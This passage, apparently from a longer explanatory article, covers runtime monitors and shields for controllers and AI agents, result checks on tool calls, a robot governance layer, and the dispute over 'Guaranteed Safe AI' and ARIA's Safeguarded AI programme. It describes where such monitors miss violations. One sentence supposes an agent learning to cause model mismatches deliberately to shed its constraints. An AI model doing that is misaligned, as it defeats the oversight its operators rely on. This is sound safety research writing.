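| Time since opening | Reading | Rise in the last second (limit) | Total rise (limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 95 litres | 2.5 (3) | 2.5 (3) |
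| 2 seconds | 97.5 litres | 2.5 (3) | 5 (5) |
| 3 seconds | 100 litres | 2.5 (3) | 7.5 (7) |

A monitor that compares only consecutive readings never raises an alarm. A monitor that also stores earlier readings raises one, but only when the water reaches the rim.

Mitsch and Platzer prove that comparing neighbouring readings is still enough if the controller chooses only actions that are safe for every level consistent with the current reading, and for every reading that could follow. For this tank, it must plan for a rise of 3 litres in the reading every second, so it may open the valve only at readings below 90.5. A second theorem covers monitors that summarise the history as a range of possible true values. The range can shrink as readings accumulate, so the controller needs a smaller safety margin. Both theorems assume that the sensor's error never exceeds the stated maximum, so they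 don't cover a broken sensor.

The same idea applies to actions that don't have quite the intended effect, such as braking when the wheels slip. The monitor can't measure the slip directly, so it checks whether any slip within the declared limit would explain the measured speed.

In simulations with precise sensors, the monitors classified every step correctly. When the simulated water tank had an imprecise sensor, 94% of the steps the monitor accepted complied with the model, so it missed some small deviations. Generating a monitor took a few seconds for the tank and about half an hour for a robot that avoids obstacles with imprecise sensors.

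### What to do after a mismatch

The simplest response is to stop, but stopping isn't always safe. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) proves that a robot can avoid every collision except those in which something hits it while it stands still. A robot could meet this standard by stopping in front of a forklift, so the paper also proves a stricter property, that the robot leaves others enough room to avoid it. This proof assumes limits on how slowly other vehicles react and how weakly they brake, so even a safe way to stop depends on an environment model.

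A fallback has a similar weakness. The theorems by Mitsch and Platzer require the fallback to be an action the verified controller could have chosen, and that verification used the model that has just failed. It therefore makes sense to choose a fallback that relies on as little of the model as possible. Closing the tank's valve is a good choice after an error in the pump's flow rate, because it works for any flow rate as long as a closed valve lets no water in. It would not work if a jammed valve had caused the alarm.

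#### Letting the agent act freely

Fulton and Platzer take a different approach, *justified speculative control*. While the observations fit the model, the agent may take only actions that the proof covers. After a mismatch, the proof no longer justifies blocking anything, so the agent may try other actions. According to Platzer, a numerical version of the monitor then acts as a reward signal to guide the agent back towards the region the model describes.

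Free action can help when every verified action is bad. At 95.5 litres, a strict program might keep the valve open because of the three-second rule, while a free agent could close it. Platzer reports that agents recovered safely in experiments, but the reward signal alone doesn't guarantee safe recovery. An agent that earned more reward without its constraints might also learn to cause mismatches deliberately. Free action therefore seems better suited to an agent in a simulator, where mistakes do little harm, than to one that can send payments.

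Fulton and Platzer have a proof for agents that start with several models, at least one of which is correct. The agent may take an action only if the monitors for all remaining models permit it, and it discards a model when its predictions are wrong. For example, an engineer may not know whether a pump delivers exactly 2 or exactly 2.5 litres a second. At first the agent follows the stricter limits for the stronger pump. It can then open the valve at 50 litres while nobody draws water, and see whether the level after a second is 52 or 52.5. With such experiments, the agent identifies the correct model with probability 1 in the long run. However, if the real pump delivers 3 litres a second, both models are wrong and the proof doesn't apply.

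#### Narrowing the model instead of replacing it

Feng and colleagues start with a model that is wide enough to contain the real environment, then narrow it as measurements arrive. In one version of their train example, a command $u$ produces the real acceleration

$$a=\theta u+\varphi$$

with unknown $\theta$ and $\varphi$. The safety proof, completed before the train moves, covers every combination within the current bounds.

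Suppose the first bounds guarantee a braking rate of only 0.8 metres per second squared. With the speed and acceleration from the earlier train example, the shield lets the train accelerate only if it has at least 1,065 metres of free track. That distance falls to 904 metres once measurements show that the brakes achieve at least 0.95 metres per second squared. If no measurements arrive, the shield keeps requiring 1,065 metres, which is cautious but safe.

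Every measurement contains random noise, so the resulting bounds hold only with a stated probability. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, a single reading needs a margin of about 0.48 to keep the risk of a wrong bound to one in a million. Averaging 100 independent readings reduces the margin to 0.048. The agent can also learn how to use its safety budget, for example whether to accept a small risk for a tighter bound now or wait for more data.

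A bound that the shield infers from measurements may apply only locally. In another version of the train example, the slope of the track is unknown but changes gradually. Suppose the slope's effect on acceleration changes by at most 0.001 metres per second squared per metre of track. If measurements show that the effect is at most 0.05 here, it may be as high as 0.15 after another 100 metres. The engineer has to prove that each rule for deriving such bounds follows from the stated assumptions.

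This approach avoids the late alarm because the shield relies on a favourable value only once there is evidence for it. The agent performs worse at first, and the shield protects only against errors that fall within the original bounds. An engineer who suspects that the brakes are worse than the widest bounds allow still needs a model monitor and a fallback.

### Cancelled bookings and sent payments

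A rising water level gives some warning, but a reservation goes directly from "confirmed" to "cancelled".

An agent that uses tools can still compare each result with the tool's declared effect. Soteria does this after every call and aborts if they don't match. Let $D(s,a)$ again be the states that the contract allows after call $a$ in state $s$, and let $s'$ be the state observed afterwards. The check passes if

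$$s'\in D(s,a)$$

This is the model monitor's test applied to a single tool. In the linked-reservations example, cancelling the parent's A1 also cancels the child's A2. If the contract declares that all other reservations stay the same, a lookup after the call reveals the mismatch, and the checker aborts the session. By then the child has no flight home. The airline can rebook the child if the seat is still free, but it may not be.

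A refund to the wrong account can be worse, because getting the money back may depend on the recipient. In both cases, the check detects the violation only after it is complete, so no fallback can prevent it.

The check still protects later actions. If an agent has to cancel 200 reservations during a strike, aborting after the first mismatch limits the damage to one family. An engineer can also create a margin by having the agent refund 1 euro, confirm that it reached the right account, and then send the rest. A wrong account number would then cost 1 euro, though a wrong amount in the second payment would still get through. Releasing payments only at the end of the day would also leave a few hours to cancel them. If none of this is possible, the protection has to come before the call, from a more complete contract or a person's approval.

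A result check also has gaps. If it reads only the tool's response, "A1: cancelled", it finds nothing wrong, because the response is true. To detect the change to A2, it has to look up reservations the call was not supposed to affect, of which there may be thousands. It can also attribute a change to the wrong cause, for instance when a colleague cancels A2 at the same moment.

Aborting can also do harm. If a mismatch stops an agent while it is moving a passenger to another flight, the agent may have cancelled the old booking but not yet made the new one. The passenger would then have no flight, so the program needs a way to complete or undo the change before it stops.

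### A governance layer for robots

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) places a program between an agent and the robot it controls to check results and recover from failures. Each of the robot's abilities, such as gripping, comes in a package that lists its preconditions, expected results and level of risk, and whether the robot can undo it. The program checks every request before the robot acts and monitors the robot while it moves. If something goes wrong, the program can pause or stop the robot, undo the action or hand control to a person.

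In 1,000 randomised simulated trials, the program intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions. It detected 61.3% of the violations that occurred during an action, while methods that check an action only beforehand detected none of them. The share of cases in which the robot continued unsafely fell from 100% to 22.2%, and 90.7% of recovery attempts succeeded.

The miss rate of 38.7% mostly reflects a number that Qin and colleagues chose, not how well any real detector works. They gave the simulated detector a fixed probability of noticing a violation in each type of environment, with an average of 60%. They also prove that if the program checks each violation once, the expected detection rate equals this average. The detection rate in the trials was 61.3%. The trials are more informative about what happens after detection, such as how often the robot recovers, although that also depends on the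 simulation.

They suggest that the extra 1.3 percentage points come from violations that last long enough for a second check. If each check notices a violation with probability $s$ and the checks are independent, the chance of noticing it within $k$ checks is

$$1-(1-s)^k$$

With $s=0.6$, three independent checks would catch 93.6% of violations, but real checks are rarely independent. If a box hides a person's hand from the camera, the second and third checks will probably miss the hand as well. More checks also don't help if the robot arm reaches the hand before the next check.

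## The dispute over guarantees that hold relative to a model

A shield's guarantee depends on its environment model, and a monitor can show that the model is wrong only after the world has departed from it. Some researchers nevertheless want to base the safety of far more powerful AI systems on such guarantees. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) makes the case for this approach. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell are among its 17 co-authors.

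Their proposal has three components. A *world model* describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification in the model. The system's outputs take effect only after the verifier approves them. The world model and the specification are broader versions of the environment model and the constraint model.

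### The argument and its premises

The case rests on five premises:

1. AI systems that could do serious harm should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants.
2. Testing alone cannot show that a system meets such a standard.
3. A world model can cover every effect of the system that matters for safety.
4. A specification can state which of these effects are acceptable.
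5. A verifier can prove that the system meets the specification in the model, or that the probability of a violation stays below a limit.

Dalrymple and colleagues support the premise about testing by pointing out that users got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, even though it had gone through months of evaluation. They also argue that a world model may be easier to understand than the AI system itself. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a policy that plays chess well. But nobody wrote rules like these for a household or an economy.

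A proof does not correct mistakes in the model or the specification, so the guarantee is only as reliable as the least reliable of the three. Suppose a proof limits the risk of serious harm to one in a million, but there is a 5% chance that the model is badly wrong, in which case the risk is 10%. The overall risk is then about 0.5%. Lowering the proof's limit to one in a billion would hardly change the overall risk.

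### Six grades of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The tank examples here are invented:

| Level | World model | Example for the hot-water tank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so the assumptions stay hidden in the training data | A controller that has only learned by trial and error |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that predicts the next water level |
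| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test against models of their own | A program that proposes equations for the pump and gives enough weight to the engineer's |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Flow limits that a heating engineer has checked one by one |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | Flow limits derived from the physics of the pump and pipes |
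| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world | "The controller never changes its signal twice within three seconds" |

A Level 5 guarantee holds even if the valve jams, but it covers only the controller's signals, not whether the cellar stays dry. A Level 4 model still has to include facts beyond the laws of physics, such as which pump the plumber installed. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly note that whether a molecule is toxic depends on the state of human cells as well as on physical laws.

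One system can combine several levels, with a strong model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that people may be unable to write an accurate enough model by hand for systems that deal with human users, the world economy or ecosystems. They hope AI can write much of the model in a form people can inspect.

### Can a model cover bodies and minds?

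Nora Ammann, a member of the same team, answers the critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She quotes at length from *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay by Andrew Dickson, who objects that any such proof will be about a simplified and uncertain picture of the world. For the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021, engineers proved that the onboard software had no bugs of certain kinds, but not that the lander would land safely or that its transistors would work.

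In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a popular software-testing tool, argues that using a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. His example is a proposal to require proof that the products of DNA synthesis machines are safe for humans. He thinks this would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because biologists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

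Ammann replies that the model has to be sound, not exact. It needn't predict a temperature if it gives a correct upper limit, such as 50 degrees. This is the idea behind the safety-transfer proof for shields. Dalrymple and colleagues would model people similarly, by listing possible behaviours and requiring the system to be safe for all of them.

One reader of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could build a conservative model of human psychology. The simplest one lets a person react to any message in any way, including by hurting someone, so the verifier would have to block every message. To let some through, the model must rule out some reactions, and each exclusion is a claim about people that may be false. The dispute is therefore largely about whether a model can be cautious enough to be true and still permit useful work. Another commenter there called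 it "risible" to think this is feasible.

Ammann's example of a successful simplification is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The hardest part to model was the soft rubber of the bat. Adding three springs to the simulation approximated the rubber well enough for the robot to beat most humans. Ammann notes that there is no proven limit on the error of this approximation. The example shows that a rough model can be good enough to win at table tennis, which is a lower standard than guaranteeing safety.

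People also change their behaviour in response to the system. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of drivers who get used to self-driving cars and become more aggressive around them. The example is meant to show why a million safe test miles may be misleading, but such a change would equally undermine a world model based on how people drove before.

### Two broader replies

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible, because the worst scenarios involve an AI system that can predict the world well enough to carry out complicated plans reliably. This does not seem to follow, since a safety model has to cover every plan that could do harm, while an attacker needs only one that works. The system's knowledge may also be spread over billions of weights in a form that nobody can audit.

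Their most general reply is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Someone who relies on tests, for example, assumes that the tests resemble real use. This is a good answer to people who reject formal models because they can be wrong, but it doesn't settle whether the models are worth the effort. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time listing specific threats and asking why each would or wouldn't cause trouble. An explicit assumption is easier to challenge, but only for people who know the subject well enough to find the mistake.

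### Uncertain starting points and long runs

Dickson next objects that predictions about the physical world require detailed and complete data on its initial state. Ammann answers that only exact predictions require this. The shield for a tank with an imprecise sensor, for example, works with a range of possible levels, so it permits fewer actions.

Dalrymple and colleagues would also include doubts about the model in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a policy that is safe in the model for $n$ steps is safe in the real world with a probability of at least

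$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

Small errors add up here, as they do in models estimated from data. With $\epsilon=0.1\%$ and 500 steps, the figure is only about 61%. The formula also requires a known $\epsilon$, and a lasting change, such as a new pump, makes the model wrong at every step from then on.

One remedy is to approve the system for a short period and verify it again before the next. The formula gives 99% for a period of 10 steps. Over 50 such periods in a row, the figure falls back to 61%, unless the check between periods uses new evidence about the world and can detect that the model has become inaccurate.

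Ammann describes a design that pairs a capable controller with a simpler backup. The verifier only has to prove that the backup could still recover if it took over within the next few steps, not that the capable controller is safe forever. This makes the proof easier, but the backup must also work in the real world.

### Whether "guaranteed" promises too much

Dickson would find it more reasonable to use formal models to roughly estimate failure rates, but thinks their advocates promise a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replies that this misdescribes the proposal, because the specification may allow a small probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues do accept several kinds of guarantee. The strictest is a proof that a violation cannot happen in the model. A weaker one is a proven limit on the probability of a violation, and the weakest is an estimate that becomes reliable only with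 enough computing time.

The guarantee holds only while the model is correct, and a model monitor tests whether it is. The commenter who called the approach risible considers runtime monitoring an excellent idea, but pointless for anyone who believes they have a guarantee. That would be right if the guarantee were unconditional. Ammann recommends model monitors along with a backup system, as do Dalrymple and colleagues.

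The worry that these guarantees create unearned confidence is stronger. A customer who hears that a system is "guaranteed safe" may not ask which model the guarantee depends on. Hatfield-Dodds supports formal verification as one of several safety methods, and objects mainly that papers claim too much for it. A developer could reduce the problem by publishing the assumptions next to the guarantee, with the evidence for each assumption.

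### A payment interface

Suppose an airline's agent sends refunds through a payment service with a published specification. Each request results in "paid", "refused" or no reply. The constraint is that no customer gets back more than they paid.

When there is no reply, the money may or may not have gone out, so a conservative model allows both. Let $p$ be the amount the customer paid, $c$ the confirmed refunds, and $u$ the refunds that got no reply. The checker permits a new refund $r$ only if

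$$c+u+r\le p$$

If a customer paid 300 euros and a request to refund the 300 euros gets no reply, the checker blocks a second attempt until the service confirms that the first one failed. The real total refunded is at most $c+u$, so it never exceeds $p$.

Most of the objections have little force here. The airline can read the starting amounts from its accounts, and the model needs to cover only three outcomes. It relies mainly on two facts: the service never sends money after reporting "refused", and nobody issues refunds by another route. Engineers can test the first and enforce the second through access rights.

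The guarantee still has limits. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. The proof also doesn't cover a thief who has taken over a customer's account and asks for a refund the customer is owed. No published specification describes what fraudsters will try, so an airline that advertised "provably safe refunds" would be claiming more than it had proved.

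### A household robot

One of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples is a household robot that should clean, tidy and fetch things while "ensuring no harm comes to humans". The world model they sketch for it covers the layouts of homes, the tasks and the robot's own constraints. The sketch doesn't mention human bodies, although the specification depends on what harms them.

An engineer could prove something narrower, for example that the robot always stops before it touches anyone. Suppose it needs half a second and 0.2 metres to stop, and people in the home move at up to 2 metres a second. The robot then has to start braking whenever someone comes within

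$$2\times0.5+0.2=1.2\text{ metres}$$

This requires only an upper bound on how fast people move and a camera that reliably detects them, not a theory of human behaviour. It would suit a robot that vacuums the floor, but a robot that has to stop 1.2 metres from people can't hand anyone a glass of water or help them out of a chair.

To permit contact, the model has to specify how much force is harmless, but a push that a healthy adult barely notices may break a frail person's hip. A robot can also do much of its harm without contact, for example by bringing the wrong tablets or leaving a bucket on the stairs. Conservative modelling works for the robot's movements near people, but nobody has shown how to extend it to "no harm".

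### The Safeguarded AI programme changes course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been funding a test of these ideas through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme. It began under David Dalrymple, whom Ammann has since succeeded as director. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the programme's original aim in 2024 was to show that advanced AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. This demonstration was meant to build a consensus that powerful AI should act on the world only through a verified "gatekeeper".

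In late 2025, ARIA made the first big change to its Safeguarded AI programme by cancelling a plan to give one organisation £18 million to develop specialised AI. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon acquire most of the necessary skills. ARIA put the money into the programme's mathematical tools instead. Dalrymple suggested a formally verified firewall as a first demonstration.

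ARIA then dropped a planned funding call for *cyber-physical* applications, in which software controls physical processes, and moved its main focus to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme had hoped to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat interface, but rapid progress has since disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

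Dalrymple cites the need for quick results and the faster feedback in information technology as reasons for the change, and does not say that the physical world proved too hard to model. But the funding has moved to problems where the critics' objections are weakest. Ammann's evidence that the approach can work also comes from software. In HACMS, an earlier American programme, formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers, including attacks on a helicopter with a crew.

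The claims have become more careful in other ways. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues expected that all parties could audit the proofs with minimal trust in each other. Ammann now lists this as an open problem, because an outsider needs good reason to believe that a proof concerns the system actually in use. She also expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to review. She suggests that for scientific models, such as those of epidemics or the economy, it may be necessary to verify consistency instead of correctness.

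In September 2026, ARIA opened a call for proposals for security software with machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". A separate team will attack each verified system, which can reveal false assumptions that the proof checker would accept.

The critics accepted this work with little change to their positions. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but doesn't consider it a substitute for making capable AI models safe. Another commenter on Ammann's reply thinks most of the wider programme is immature but expects AI to help with software security.

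The two sides still disagree about whether success with software will carry over to the physical world. ARIA is letting its first cyber-physical projects finish, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, and plans to return to areas such as energy, transport and medical devices as its tools improve. "Robotics in human environments" is still listed as a possible application, but the programme is due to end in late 2027.
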